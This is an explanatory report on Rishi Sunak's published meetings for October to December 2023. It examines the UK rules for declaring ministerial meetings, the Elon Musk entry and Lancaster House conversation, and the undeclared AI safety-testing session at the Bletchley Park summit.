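# Rishi Sunak's published meetings for October to December 2023 and the Bletchley Park AI summit

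## What is a ministerial meetings return, and what has to go in it?

A ministerial meetings return is the list that a UK government department publishes each quarter of its ministers' meetings with people and organisations outside government. It is a table with columns for the minister, the date, the organisation or individual, and the purpose of the meeting. The Prime Minister also has a return, which the Cabinet Office publishes for the Prime Minister's Office at 10 Downing Street (No 10). The Cabinet Office is the department that supports the Prime Minister and writes the rules for meetings returns.

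The Cabinet Office (2024) published the return for Rishi Sunak's meetings of October to December 2023 on 21 March 2024. Six of its 33 entries mention artificial intelligence. Only one of those six, the entry for Elon Musk on 2 November, records a meeting with the head of a company building the most advanced AI models.

That was the second day of the AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society attended. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the UK convened it to settle the next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Several of the largest AI companies attended the summit but do not appear in Sunak's return. Their absence may mean that no meeting took place, or only that the rules did not require an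 entry.

### The duty to publish

The duty comes from the Ministerial Code, the Prime Minister's rules of conduct for ministers. Successive governments have revised the Cabinet Office's *Ministerial Code* (2010), most recently in June 2026, but it is still not a statute. According to *Lobbying, Disclosure and Access to Government*, a June 2026 scorecard of reforms by the anti-corruption group Transparency International UK, no Act of Parliament yet requires a Prime Minister to issue the code, and the Prime Minister still decides whether a minister has broken it. Prime Ministers therefore enforce the duty on their own returns.

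The practical rules are in the Cabinet Office's guidance *Ministers' gifts (given and received), travel, hospitality received and meetings*, dated 2 April 2024, which covers meetings in Annex D. The minister's private office, the small team of civil servants who run the minister's diary, ideally records meetings as they happen. Within a month of the quarter's end, the senior principal private secretary clears a draft and the department sends it to a Transparency Data team in the Cabinet Office for an advisory check. After that team comments, the minister or the same private secretary clears the final version, and the department publishes it on a date that No 10 sets. The permanent secretary, the department's top civil servant, is responsible for quality and punctuality, and the minister is responsible for accuracy.

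The deadline for the October to December return is the end of March, and Sunak's was published ten days early. Even so, it appeared twenty weeks after a meeting it lists for 2 November. The procedure gives nobody outside government a role in checking the list, and small errors get through. For example, the explanatory sentence on the page for this return describes special advisers' meetings with the media, and matches the template for a different publication almost word for word.

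### What counts as a meeting

Under Annex D, a department has to declare any meeting its minister holds in an official capacity with an outside organisation, or with an individual who represents only their own interests. This includes conversations during a visit, in Britain or abroad, although the visit itself generally does not count. Formal video and audio meetings count, as do phone calls that replace an official meeting or take the form of one. Party conferences are mostly exempt because ministers attend them as politicians. Constituency meetings are also exempt unless they affect the minister's government role.

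Many encounters are harder to classify. For these, the Cabinet Office suggests that departments consider whether the minister and at least one outsider discussed government business or policy, and whether the encounter used government resources. The test is optional (departments "may" apply it), and it is unclear whether an encounter has to meet both parts. A talk about AI regulation would meet both in a minister's office, but only the first over dinner at a friend's house. Transparency International UK (2024) takes the firmer view that, under the Ministerial Code, ministers should report any discussion of official business to their departments, even at social occasions, which would mean the dinner belongs in the return.

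Once a department has decided that a meeting took place, it names the organisation but not the people who represented it, apparently because they were there for the organisation's interests, whereas someone who speaks only for themselves has no other name to be listed under. A private person without a public profile is listed by a description such as "Widow of veteran". Departments do name newspaper and broadcasting owners, editors, senior editorial staff and chief executives, along with their job titles and organisations, and must declare every meeting with them, even a purely social one.

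There is no similar exception for the heads of technology companies. A company's entry looks the same whether it sent its chief executive or a junior lobbyist. Musk's meeting, for example, appears in Sunak's return under "Tesla Inc/SpaceX/X Corp". Departments should list each organisation at a roundtable, but where listing them all is impractical they may use a collective label, such as "roundtable with UK broadband providers".

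The purpose column is supposed to be short and informative. Departments should give the main topics and any particular policy or law that the discussion affected, and should avoid phrases like "introductory meeting" or "informal catch-up". The Cabinet Office's model entry describes a discussion at the National Space Centre about the National Space Strategy and UK investment in the space sector. The twenty-word entry gives the subject but not what the minister heard or promised.

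Departments also leave out information about meetings where disclosure would engage an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act 2000, the law under which the public can request official records. The guidance picks out the sections most likely to apply:

- sections 23 and 24, on the security services and national security
- section 26, on defence
- sections 35 and 36, on the making of government policy and the conduct of public affairs
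- section 43, on commercial interests

Some of these exemptions are broad. Almost any conversation between a Prime Minister and an AI company about future regulation concerns policy still being developed, and many involve commercial matters. The Cabinet Office asks departments to consider whether they could still declare such a meeting by describing it carefully, particularly where a public record of it already exists. That should favour disclosing anything the government itself publicised at the summit. But the guidance provides no placeholder for a withheld meeting. If a department relies on an exemption, the return has no row for the meeting, so readers cannot tell a withheld meeting from one that never happened.

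Departments also don't have to declare meetings about contract business, such as a meeting with an IT supplier about services they already buy. They must declare a wider discussion with the same supplier about trends in its industry.

### Conferences, speeches and foreign governments

Point 16 of Annex D is the most important passage for an event like the AI Safety Summit. Under it, visits, speeches, receptions, media interviews and attendance at seminars or conferences "would not automatically be classed as meetings". Departments decide case by case, on the same principle as in other cases of doubt. An event becomes a meeting if, through active engagement, the minister "took away views and discussion points from attendees" on government business. The Cabinet Office's two examples of active engagement are a substantive question-and-answer session and an in-depth discussion.

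Whether a meeting should be declared therefore depends more on what the minister did than on who else was there. A Prime Minister who opens a conference, shakes hands with forty chief executives and leaves has not held a meeting for these purposes. If the Prime Minister sits down with a few of them for an hour and asks what they think of a plan to test their models, the department should declare it, even if it happens at the conference. Much of what happens at a summit falls between these two cases. If a chief executive uses three minutes at a reception to make one pointed remark about regulation, and the Prime Minister remembers it, an official who works for the Prime Minister has to decide whether that counts as a meeting, and could reasonably decide either way.

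Departments do not normally declare ministers' meetings with foreign governments, devolved governments or other British public bodies, such as government departments and executive agencies. If an outside organisation or individual also attends, however, the department must declare the meeting, naming only the outside participants. This applies to diplomatic meetings too, including the summit session on 2 November in which selected governments and ten AI businesses discussed safety testing.

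When two ministers attend the same meeting, their private offices should agree on its purpose and the list of attendees. This gives outsiders a limited way to check one return against the other. If Sunak and Michelle Donelan, who then led the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), both met a company in one declarable meeting, both returns should list it with the same description.

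### Which rules applied in late 2023

Strictly speaking, the April 2024 text did not govern Sunak's return. The Cabinet Office first published its guidance on 14 December 2023, about two weeks before the quarter ended, by attaching it to one of its existing web pages of instructions. That page, *How to publish ministerial gifts, hospitality, travel and meetings* (2024), gives January to March 2024 as the first period the guidance covers. The Cabinet Office's *How to publish senior officials' business expenses, hospitality and meetings* (2023) and *How to publish special advisers' gifts, hospitality and meetings* give the same starting point.

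Departments had guidance before April 2024, but it was not published. When an MP asked for its publication, the Cabinet Office said in a written answer that the guidance was "internal" and existed to help civil servants collect the data. The answer is available on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary business. The April 2024 document is therefore the closest published statement of the rules officials were following in November 2023.

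The older, unpublished guidance was probably close to the published text. The change log in the April version lists only the rewording of the freedom of information exemption, so the text on conferences and foreign governments dates from December 2023 at the latest. Officials also had the December version available while they were finishing Sunak's return in early 2024. The older guidance could still have set a different test for conferences. Anyone arguing that No 10 broke the rules by omitting a meeting at Bletchley Park has to rely on a later text and should acknowledge that.

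### Advisers and officials

A company can also try to reach a Prime Minister through the people around him, and most of those conversations never appear in a published list. Special advisers, the political appointees who work for ministers, declare only their meetings with senior media figures under the Cabinet Office's *Special advisers' gifts and hospitality received, and meetings with Senior Media Figures* (2024). An adviser in No 10 could therefore have met every AI company at the summit without having to declare any of those meetings.

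Only a small group of senior civil servants must declare their meetings. The Cabinet Office's *Senior Officials' business expenses, hospitality received and meetings with external organisations* (2024) covers permanent secretaries, directors general, finance and commercial directors, and directors responsible for a project in the government's major projects portfolio. A director in charge of AI policy who is not responsible for such a project does not have to declare meetings. Coverage was much the same two years later, when the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption (2026) described releases that included directors general and some directors, mainly on the commercial and finance side.

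As an example of the gap for advisers, Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) cites a May 2026 Guardian report that a key business aide to Keir Starmer, Prime Minister at the time, had held 16 undisclosed meetings with major US technology companies. The group also points out that ministers need not report contact with lobbyists by WhatsApp, email or impromptu phone call. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that the US technology company Palantir had lobbied a health minister over WhatsApp about using its software on patients' records. The exchange became public only through a campaign organisation's freedom of information request.

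### Changes since 2024

The tests for meetings have not changed. The government reissued its guidance on 30 January 2025 as the Cabinet Office's *Ministers' overseas travel and meetings* (2025) and kept the wording on cases of doubt, conferences and foreign governments. Gifts and hospitality now go into the Cabinet Office's *Register of Ministers' Gifts and Hospitality* (2025), which is published monthly and gives the estimated value of hospitality where possible. Meetings are still published on the old timetable. For example, the Cabinet Office (2026) published the Prime Minister's meetings for April to June 2026 on 24 September.

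Transparency International UK's June 2026 scorecard measures progress on *Standards Matter 2*, a set of recommendations that the Committee on Standards in Public Life made in 2021. The organisation credits the December 2023 guidance with fuller minimum standards for describing meetings. Otherwise it finds little progress on meetings returns: they are still quarterly, they are no easier to find in one place, and the guidance does not mention WhatsApp. Quarterly reporting is not unusual, since the lobbying registers in the same scorecard range from monthly reports in Canada to twice-yearly ones in Scotland.

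In July 2026 the Ethics and Integrity Commission (2026) proposed a larger overhaul in its report on lobbying and access to government decision-making. The Commission had been set up in October 2025, according to the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards. Spotlight on Corruption's *The lobbying review* (2026) summarises the proposals. Departments would submit returns every month, with more detail on the purpose of meetings, and these would be published within two months. The returns would cover all meetings between special advisers and lobbyists, as well as informal meetings and WhatsApp messages. A single digital platform would hold them alongside a register of all lobbyists. Under these rules, Sunak's November 2023 meetings would have been published by about the end of January 2024, and his advisers' meetings with AI companies would also have been published.

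The government had not adopted the recommendations by late November 2026. The Ethics and Integrity Commission urged faster reform in its *Annual Letter to the Prime Minister on the health of ethical standards*, dated 13 October. Nine days later, its chair, Doug Chalmers, called the government's transparency data "patchy and disparate" in the Commission's *A trustworthy government must embrace openness*. On 24 November, the day before the House of Commons was due to debate lobbying transparency, the journalist Geoghegan (2026) published *We know how to fix Westminster sleaze. Why is my government waiting?*, in which the Labour MP Phil Brickell appealed to his own party's ministers to act.

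## Which meetings about AI does the return list, and what lies behind the Elon Musk entry?

Most of Sunak's published meetings in the quarter had no stated connection with AI. The UK government's *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, October to December 2023* (2024) has 33 entries, eight of them for meetings with newspaper owners, editors and senior broadcasters. Six of the eight were on 1 and 2 October, during the Conservative Party conference. The other two were with Lord Rothermere, chairman of the Daily Mail's parent company, and with Rupert Murdoch and two of his executives. Sunak also met investment firms and state funds six times (five of them on 27 November), schools and other education bodies four times, and the Metropolitan Police twice. The remaining entries include Nissan, HSBC, AstraZeneca, the chief executive of Southampton Football Club, and the Lady Chief Justice, who heads the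 judiciary of England and Wales.

The return may be the only official record of some of these conversations. Byline Times (2024) made freedom of information requests about Sunak's meetings with journalists and media owners in the previous quarter, July to September 2023. Officials had taken no minutes at any of these meetings, which they described as "social or informal". A special adviser had been present, but no independent civil servant.

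### The six entries that mention AI

| Date (2023) | Organisation or individual | Purpose, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Samsung Group, Samsung UK | South Korea's state visit, Samsung's UK operations, AI |
| 12 October | Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation, Breakthrough Energy | Sustainable energy, funding for UK projects, the Global Investment Summit, AI |
| 30 October | Schmidt Futures, Citadel | UK Biobank, AI safety, the UK as a place for philanthropy |
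| 2 November | Tesla Inc/SpaceX/X Corp | Development of AI, AI safety and regulation, the technology ecosystem |
| 3 November | Archbishop of Canterbury | Regular meeting on topical issues, including the AI summit |
| 27 November | Mubadala Investment Company | Mubadala's investment partnership with the UK, AI infrastructure, investment trends |

Two of these entries list AI last, without any detail. Samsung makes phones and the memory chips that AI data centres use, so it had several possible reasons to raise the subject, and the entry doesn't show which one applied. The reason for discussing AI at the 12 October meeting is also unclear. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, helped to set up both organisations listed, so he probably attended. The Gates Foundation funds work on health and poverty, while Breakthrough Energy backs clean energy technology. Sunak and his guests may have discussed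 AI as a tool for that work, as an investment or as a risk.

Mubadala, an investment company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, had a more definite interest because it was a possible source of money for "AI infrastructure", which usually means data centres, chips and the power to run them. The Archbishop was there for one of his regular meetings with the Prime Minister. The summit, which had ended the day before, was one of several news items on the agenda.

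The entry for 30 October is easier to explain because the government made an announcement the same day. Schmidt Futures was the philanthropic organisation of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive and chairman of Google, and his wife Wendy. Citadel is the hedge fund that Ken Griffin founded and runs. The UK government's *Philanthropic partnership unlocks £32 million for the future of best-in-class UK Biobank* (2023) announced that Schmidt and Griffin were giving $10 million each to UK Biobank, a research database of genetic and health information from half a million volunteers. The government promised to match private donations up to £25 million, and suggested that researchers could use AI to analyse cancer samples.

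Talks about the gift had begun months earlier. According to the Financial Times' *Ken Griffin and Eric Schmidt invest $10mn each in UK genetics database*, Michelle Donelan had already disclosed that the government was discussing a donation of up to $20 million with Schmidt Futures. Sunak's meeting was almost certainly connected with the gifts, given its date and the reference to Biobank. Schmidt and Griffin are the most likely attendees, but the return lists only their organisations, and the press release quotes both men without mentioning a meeting with the Prime Minister. The gifts do not explain why AI safety was on the agenda as a separate topic, two days before the summit opened. Schmidt often spoke about AI, but he no longer ran a company building frontier models.

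A search of the return for "AI" may also miss relevant meetings. Sunak met Spotify on 8 November to discuss "Digital markets and the UK innovation ecosystem", probably because Parliament was then considering a bill on competition in digital markets. Spotify uses machine learning to recommend music, so they could easily have discussed AI, but the stated purpose gives no reason to count this as an AI meeting.

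### The wording of the Musk entry

The full purpose listed for 2 November is "Development of AI, AI Safety and Regulation and the technology ecosystem". None of the other five purposes begins with AI or refers to regulation.

"Development of AI" could mean the progress of the technology in general or the work of Musk's own companies. "AI Safety and Regulation" was the subject of the summit and of Sunak's own policy. Kinnard (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, that Britain had no plans for specific AI legislation and that Sunak wanted to understand the technology before regulating it. Any owner of an AI company had a stake in whether he kept to that position. "The technology ecosystem" is vaguer still and could cover start-ups, investors, universities or all of them. The eleven-word entry mentions no particular law or policy and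 does not show whether Musk asked for anything.

Officials used slashes in the entry for "Tesla Inc/SpaceX/X Corp" but separated organisations with commas elsewhere in the return, as in "Schmidt Futures, Citadel LLC". The slashes suggest that one person was representing all three companies. That person was Musk, who ran the carmaker and the rocket company and owned X, the social network formerly called Twitter. His name does not appear anywhere in the return because departments list organisations and not their representatives. No 10 did not always follow this practice. The UK government's *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, April to June 2024* (2024) includes an entry for "Jonathan Haidt and New York University Stern School of Business".

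The entry also omits xAI, the company with the most direct interest in the topics listed. Musk had launched it in July 2023 to build machines with human-level intelligence, according to *AI will render all jobs obsolete, Elon Musk tells AI safety summit* (2023), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. xAI had its own place in the summit's safety-testing session. It released its first model to testers on the weekend after Musk's evening with Sunak, according to GZERO Media's *OK, Doomer* (2023). Without xAI, the entry appears to record a discussion of AI with a carmaker, a rocket company and a social network.

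There is no public explanation for the omission. The simplest explanation is that an official wrote down the companies Musk was best known for. Most press reports that week also introduced him as the head of Tesla or the owner of X.

### The Lancaster House conversation

Musk spent part of that evening on stage with Sunak. Sunak had advertised the event on X as "In conversation with Elon Musk", scheduled for Thursday night after the summit, according to PublicTechnology's *Rishi Sunak and Elon Musk to talk AI in online event* (2023). His post included a video in which the number on the door of 10 Downing Street turned into the X logo.

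Sunak and Musk spoke at a business reception at Lancaster House, a government-owned mansion in central London. More than 300 business leaders attended, according to *Elon Musk tells Rishi Sunak AI will reach a point ...* (Villegas, 2023) in the Scottish magazine Holyrood. Priya Lakhani, the founder of an AI education company, introduced the speakers, and Sunak asked most of the questions. The Irish Times reported that the conversation lasted 40 minutes, while Villegas and the Press Association reported 50. Questions from the audience may account for the difference.

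No 10 controlled the coverage closely. Guests from the technology industry could ask questions but journalists could not, according to the BBC's *There will come a point when no job is needed*. No 10 kept television cameras out and released its own footage. A New Statesman writer, seated with the press in the back rows, reported that X had exclusive broadcast rights and that television channels had to take their pictures from it. Some advance reports said there would be a live stream, but X showed the conversation only afterwards.

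The magazine Skeptic published a lightly edited transcript in June 2024. It lacks the audience's questions and some passages that newspapers quoted, but it covers most of what Sunak and Musk said about policy.

On regulation, Sunak described that day's agreement that governments should test models before release, and asked what else "governments like ours" should do. Musk replied that government had a role wherever public safety was at risk. He said technology companies unused to regulators would find them annoying, but "having a referee is a good thing". He claimed to disagree with less than one per cent of the regulations his own companies faced. When Sunak asked whether governments could build expertise fast enough, Musk suggested that they could do a lot of good just by understanding the models and warning the public, even without firm rules or the power to enforce them. Sunak said he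 hoped to do better than that.

Musk estimated that AI was growing at least five times more capable each year, and thought it would probably do more good than harm, though the chance of it going wrong was "not zero percent". Sunak asked about open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. Musk estimated that they were six to twelve months behind closed ones, and slightly preferred open models because outsiders can at least look inside them. But he added that a model is a huge file of numbers, and that reading them does not reveal how it will behave. He also wanted an off switch for humanoid robots, in case a software update made them hostile. Sunak's decision to invite China to the summit was contested, but Musk called China's presence "essential".

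Sunak and Musk disagreed most clearly about jobs. Sunak argued that AI was already creating work, that it mostly helped people do their jobs better, and that good education would let them keep up. Musk predicted that "there will come a point where no job is needed" and that everyone would have a "universal high income". According to The Independent, Sunak replied, "I'm someone who believes work gives you meaning".

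They also talked about start-ups. Sunak wanted to bring over the culture of Silicon Valley, where people give up a regular pay cheque to found a company and are "comfortable with failure", according to LBC's *Sunak branded ‘out of touch’ for saying people should give up pay* (2023), a Press Association report.

In the transcript Musk asks for nothing on behalf of Tesla, SpaceX, X or xAI, and Sunak does not raise their business in Britain. However, Musk does give Sunak his views on a testing policy that Sunak was setting as Prime Minister and that would apply to Musk's own AI company.

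### Reactions to the event

Some people objected to the interview before it took place. In PoliticsHome's *AI Experts Find Rishi Sunak And Elon Musk Interview "Depressing"*, Tania Duarte of the non-profit We and AI called the Downing Street video a surrender of "the seat of democracy" to a private firm. Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science policy at University College London, thought a Prime Minister serious about making policy would have invited different people.

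Afterwards the complaints were mostly about Sunak's manner. The New Statesman called the conversation a "fawning, softball interview" and pointed out that Sunak had let Musk profess his support for regulation, although Musk had posted less than a month earlier that regulation was slowly strangling civilisation. Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank, found the conversation "oddly deferential" and doubted that No 10 had needed to let Musk frame so much of it. Gill also complained that Musk's claims about work and friendship went unchallenged. The complaint about work is too harsh, since Sunak gave his own, more cautious view before Musk spoke and defended the value of work afterwards. But he did not press Musk on regulation, where Musk had most at stake.

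Politicians were harsher. Ed Vaizey, a Conservative peer and former culture minister, called Musk's inclusion a "pathetic gimmick". *Labour accuses Sunak of angling for a post-No 10 job* (Stacey, 2023) reports that Labour suggested Sunak was looking for a job after Downing Street. On 15 November Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, accused Sunak in the Commons of "fanboying".

A week later, the Labour MP Daniel Zeichner asked what Sunak had thought he might learn from Musk (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2023). The question resembled the Cabinet Office's test for a meeting, but Sunak did not mention anything he had learned. He replied that Zeichner, who represented Cambridge, failed to understand how much technology companies mattered to the economy, and that the world had seen Britain leading on AI.

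Sunak had given the BBC a better defence during the summit. He said Musk had something useful to contribute because he had invested in and developed AI, and had warned of its risks for over a decade. A Conservative backbencher told PoliticsHome that the only thing worse than talking to Musk was not talking to him. A Labour shadow minister agreed that the government had to engage with someone so powerful, but objected to a public question-and-answer session that promoted both men. This seems the fairest criticism, and it implies that a private meeting with officials taking notes would have been easier to justify than the public event at Lancaster House.

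Others were less worried. Gill judged the summit a success overall and counted Musk's support for inviting China among the things that went well for Sunak. Gray, in the Spectator article *The banality of Elon’s chat with Rishi*, called the talk "essentially banal" and found it hard either to enjoy or to hate.

### A public event, a private meeting or both?

The entry could refer to the conversation on stage, a private meeting the same day, or both. Anyone can find out most of what Musk told the Prime Minister if it refers only to the conversation on stage, but if they also met privately, the entry's eleven words are the only public information about that meeting.

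The entry could refer to the public conversation, which certainly happened. Sunak and Musk discussed the development of AI, its safety and regulation, and start-up culture, which fairly matches the entry's phrase "the technology ecosystem". Sunak also asked Musk for advice on AI policy in front of the audience, and an official could reasonably have treated that as the kind of in-depth discussion that the Cabinet Office's guidance counts as a meeting.

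The Musk entry gives a small reason for doubt. Officials noted the setting of several other meetings in the return, marking six media meetings "Party Conference" and describing the one with Southampton's chief executive as following a "personal visit". Nothing in the Musk entry indicates a public event, a reception or an interview. But officials may have been inconsistent, and any private conversation that evening would probably have covered the same subjects.

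Three other pieces of evidence point to a private meeting, and none of them is strong:

- Before the event, Politics.co.uk's *Rishi Sunak set for talks with Elon Musk in No 10* (2023) reported that Musk would go to Downing Street for talks. The article also placed the X conversation there, which turned out to be wrong, so the "talks" may have been the same event.
- Skeptic's editors wrote that the two men had a private conversation at the Prime Minister's residence and then a public one. They gave no source, and were writing almost eight months later.
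- Newsio reprinted an official photograph from 2 November with a caption that reads "talks to Elon Musk. 10 Downing Street". The address may be where the photographer took the picture, or only part of No 10's standard credit. The article around it is about the Lancaster House conversation.

The last two could also have the same cause, if Skeptic's editors relied on advance reports or on captions like this one. Sunak also had little time, since he gave a press conference at Bletchley Park and then, by Stacey's account, "rushed" to central London. He could still have spent some time alone with Musk before or after they went on stage. It would be surprising if the two had not spoken privately at all that evening, but any such conversation may not have amounted to a meeting.

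No published freedom of information reply or parliamentary answer appears to settle the question. The government usually answers such questions by referring to its published records. When an MP asked in September 2024 whether Starmer, by then Prime Minister, planned to meet Musk, the minister Georgia Gould answered that details of ministers' meetings are published on the government's website, according to Parallel Parliament's *Elon Musk* (2024). For 2 November 2023, the published record is the same Musk entry. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) to a request about the summit's cost gives a single total of £27.7 million and does not mention the evening at Lancaster House.

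## Which contacts with AI companies at the summit are missing, and why?

The largest gap in Sunak's return is the safety-testing session on the second day of the summit. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the official statement of what the session agreed, lists ten businesses as participants: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. They met representatives of ten countries and the European Union. Sunak's return names none of the ten businesses on that date. The entry for Musk also omits xAI and lists only his other companies.

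The participants agreed that governments should take part in testing new models before and after release, especially for national security risks. Until then, developers had mostly tested their own models. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, explained the change to MPs on 8 November (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). He thought OpenAI had acted responsibly in spending six months testing GPT-4, largely in-house. But he argued that companies don't know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats, and that competition would push them to release future models sooner. The agreement was voluntary, and Clifford accepted that in theory a company could "walk away from it tomorrow".

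The new agreement may also have added little to earlier promises. In *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, Perrigo (2023) pointed out that Sunak had announced in June early access to models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Perrigo did not explain how the new agreement differed.

### Who was in the room

Sunak almost certainly chaired the session. The UK government's programme, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), said in advance that he would "convene a small group of governments, companies and experts" on the second day. Clifford later told MPs that the day had two tracks. Sunak chaired one, for "like-minded countries only", and Donelan chaired the other, to which ministers from all 28 countries, including China, were invited.

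Clifford counted nine developers on the guest list for Sunak's track, while the official statement has ten, probably because it counts Google and Google DeepMind separately. Seven of the nine had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and the organisers added Mistral, a young French company, and Musk's company. Clifford called Musk's company "X", but the statement lists xAI. Clifford was one of the summit's organisers and seems to have confused the two companies a week after it, so xAI's absence from Sunak's return looks more like a mistake than a decision.

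The statement describes the company participants only as "industry leaders". Discerning Data's *Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) names Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Adam Selipsky of Amazon Web Services and Brad Smith of Microsoft as attending the summit. Perrigo reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Inflection, spoke at a press conference there. The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023) quotes Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in support of the new AI Safety Institute. These people are the most likely to have represented their companies in the session, but none of these accounts places them there, and none names anyone for Google, Meta or Mistral.

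Similarly, Musk's name in the record for 2 November doesn't show that he took part in the testing talks. He was at the summit, the organisers invited his company, and Clifford told MPs that all nine developers had signed up. On the eve of the talks, The National (2023) reported that the leaders of xAI and five other AI businesses would attend. Musk may well have been there, but a colleague could have gone in his place.

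### Should No 10 have declared the session?

The case for declaring the session is strong under the published guidance, because it looks like the active engagement that turns part of a conference into a meeting. The Prime Minister chaired a small, closed discussion of his policy with the companies it would affect, and the discussion ended in an agreement about what they and the government would each do. The presence of foreign governments did not remove the duty to declare it.

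Participants also raised ideas over the two days that went further than the agreement, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Several suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law or regulation. Others proposed that developers should have to prove some models safe before releasing them, or that governments should test models while companies were still training them. The summary does not attribute these ideas to anyone or record which came up in front of Sunak, but any of them could have cost the companies in the room a great deal.

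The first of three arguments on the other side is that the guidance leaves conferences to the department's judgement, so an official could have treated the whole summit as one conference. This reading is possible, but it does not distinguish a plenary speech from a working session with a separate guest list.

The second is that the companies' attendance was already public. The government published all ten names on the day, along with a much fuller account of the subject than a return normally gives. In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) thanked "the companies here today" for agreeing to deepen Britain's access to their models. It is hard to see what No 10 could have hoped to conceal by leaving the session out. But earlier publicity does not exempt a meeting from being listed, and searching the returns for "OpenAI" will not turn up the government's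 press release.

Third, the published guidance dates from after the summit, so the rules in force on 2 November may have treated conferences differently.

A freedom of information exemption is a less likely explanation. Clifford told MPs that the agreements on access to models were full of commercial and security sensitivities. Those might justify withholding the terms of the agreements, but not a list of names the government had already released.

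A row in the return would also have given the public new information, because No 10 would have had to name the other outside organisations as well as the businesses. The Chair's Summary mentions that civil society representatives met leaders and AI developers on 2 November, but the statement on safety testing names only governments and businesses. Few civil society representatives apparently attended. Kak (2023), in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, told government leaders and AI executives that day that she was "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room". Kak runs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. She did not say which session she was addressing.

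### The Deputy Prime Minister's entries

The best evidence of how officials applied the rules is the entry for a roundtable held by Oliver Dowden, then Deputy Prime Minister. The Cabinet Office (2024) lists it as held on 2 November "with businesses and civil society to discuss the risks and opportunities of AI". The entry names 15 organisations, including nine of the ten businesses from the safety-testing session (all but xAI). The other six are the University of Montreal, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Schmidt Futures, the Institute for Advanced Study, the investment firm Greylock Partners and AI Now.

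This was probably not the session that Sunak chaired. The UK government's summaries of the second day's roundtables show that Dowden chaired a discussion of international priorities for AI up to 2028, which fits his entry well. The National had reported that Sunak would discuss the same five-year period with governments before the companies joined him. An Associated Press report carried by Newsday describes Sunak's roundtable with politicians from the EU, the UN and four countries. Dowden may therefore have been hosting the companies while Sunak talked to the governments.

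If so, Dowden declared his group discussion at the summit and Sunak did not declare his. If Dowden's entry does refer to the safety-testing session, both returns should have included it. Either way, it is difficult to argue that roundtables at Bletchley Park fell outside the rules, because the Cabinet Office writes those rules and published both returns.

Dowden also declared individual meetings with Stability AI, Cohere and Scale AI on 1 November, and with Meta and Microsoft on 2 November. He gave the same purpose for all five, "AI policy and the UK investment landscape". So companies did hold private talks with a senior minister around the summit, and at least one minister's private office listed them individually.

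Donelan's record is closer to Sunak's. She declared nothing on either day of the summit, although she opened it and chaired or co-chaired two roundtables. But an opening speech is not a meeting, and Clifford described her track on the second day as a discussion between countries, which ministers do not normally have to declare. Sunak's omission is harder to explain this way. Under the April 2024 wording, No 10 should have declared the session, but there is no sign that anyone meant to hide it. An official most likely recorded the whole day as a conference.

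### How No 10 treated other large events

No 10 had disclosed more earlier in the year. The UK government's *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, April to June 2023* (2023) includes a dinner at Downing Street on 12 June to mark the start of London Tech Week. The entry names 31 organisations, including Google DeepMind and Cohere, and the author Simon Sinek. Officials listed these guests even though they described the dinner as "informal engagement with tech entrepreneurs".

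The entry for 24 April is a closer comparison than the Downing Street dinner because it covers a large business event, Business Connect. It lists 20 organisations, including Microsoft UK, with which Sunak had "informal engagement" there. If informal conversation at such an event belongs in a return, a formal discussion around a table at Bletchley Park should too. The same return lists a roundtable on frontier AI with DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI in May.

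By the end of the year the practice looks different. For 27 November, the day of the Global Investment Summit, the UK government lists five separate meetings between Sunak and investors, but no session or reception at the event. No 10 still declared other group meetings that quarter, listing 19 organisations at a roundtable on a proposed school qualification and ten companies at a meeting of the Prime Minister's Business Council. Officials seem to have declared Sunak's own roundtables and his one-to-one meetings on the day of a conference, but not the conference's group sessions.

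The Bletchley Park entries fit this pattern, since they list Musk but leave out the safety-testing session. The passage on conferences in the December 2023 guidance may be one cause, but other ministers' offices had the same text and read it more broadly. For 27 November, Dowden declared ten individual meetings, a lunch with nine organisations (including Google DeepMind) and even a panel discussion on the creative industries. Andrew Griffith, a minister at DSIT, listed 15 companies whose representatives he had met at the investment summit. The entries probably differ because private offices made their own judgements.

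Keir Starmer's visit to the Washington office of Palantir, the US data analysis company, on 27 February 2025 tested a related part of the rules. Starmer went with Lord Mandelson, then the British ambassador, and his return for that quarter does not include the visit. The Cabinet Office minister Nick Thomas-Symonds told an MP that it "was not a formal meeting" (Parallel Parliament's *Palantir*, 2025). When another question asked why the visit was outside the scope of the return, he referred back to an answer of the same date (Parallel Parliament's *Palantir*, 2026). In March 2026 he added that Starmer had heard a short presentation, toured the premises and met staff (Parallel Parliament's *Lord Mandelson*, 2026). A tour and a presentation could reasonably count as a visit, which departments do not usually declare. But the test in the guidance, which by then clearly applied, is whether Starmer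 discussed government business with Palantir's representatives, however informally. Thomas-Symonds's description does not settle that.

### What DSIT's return adds

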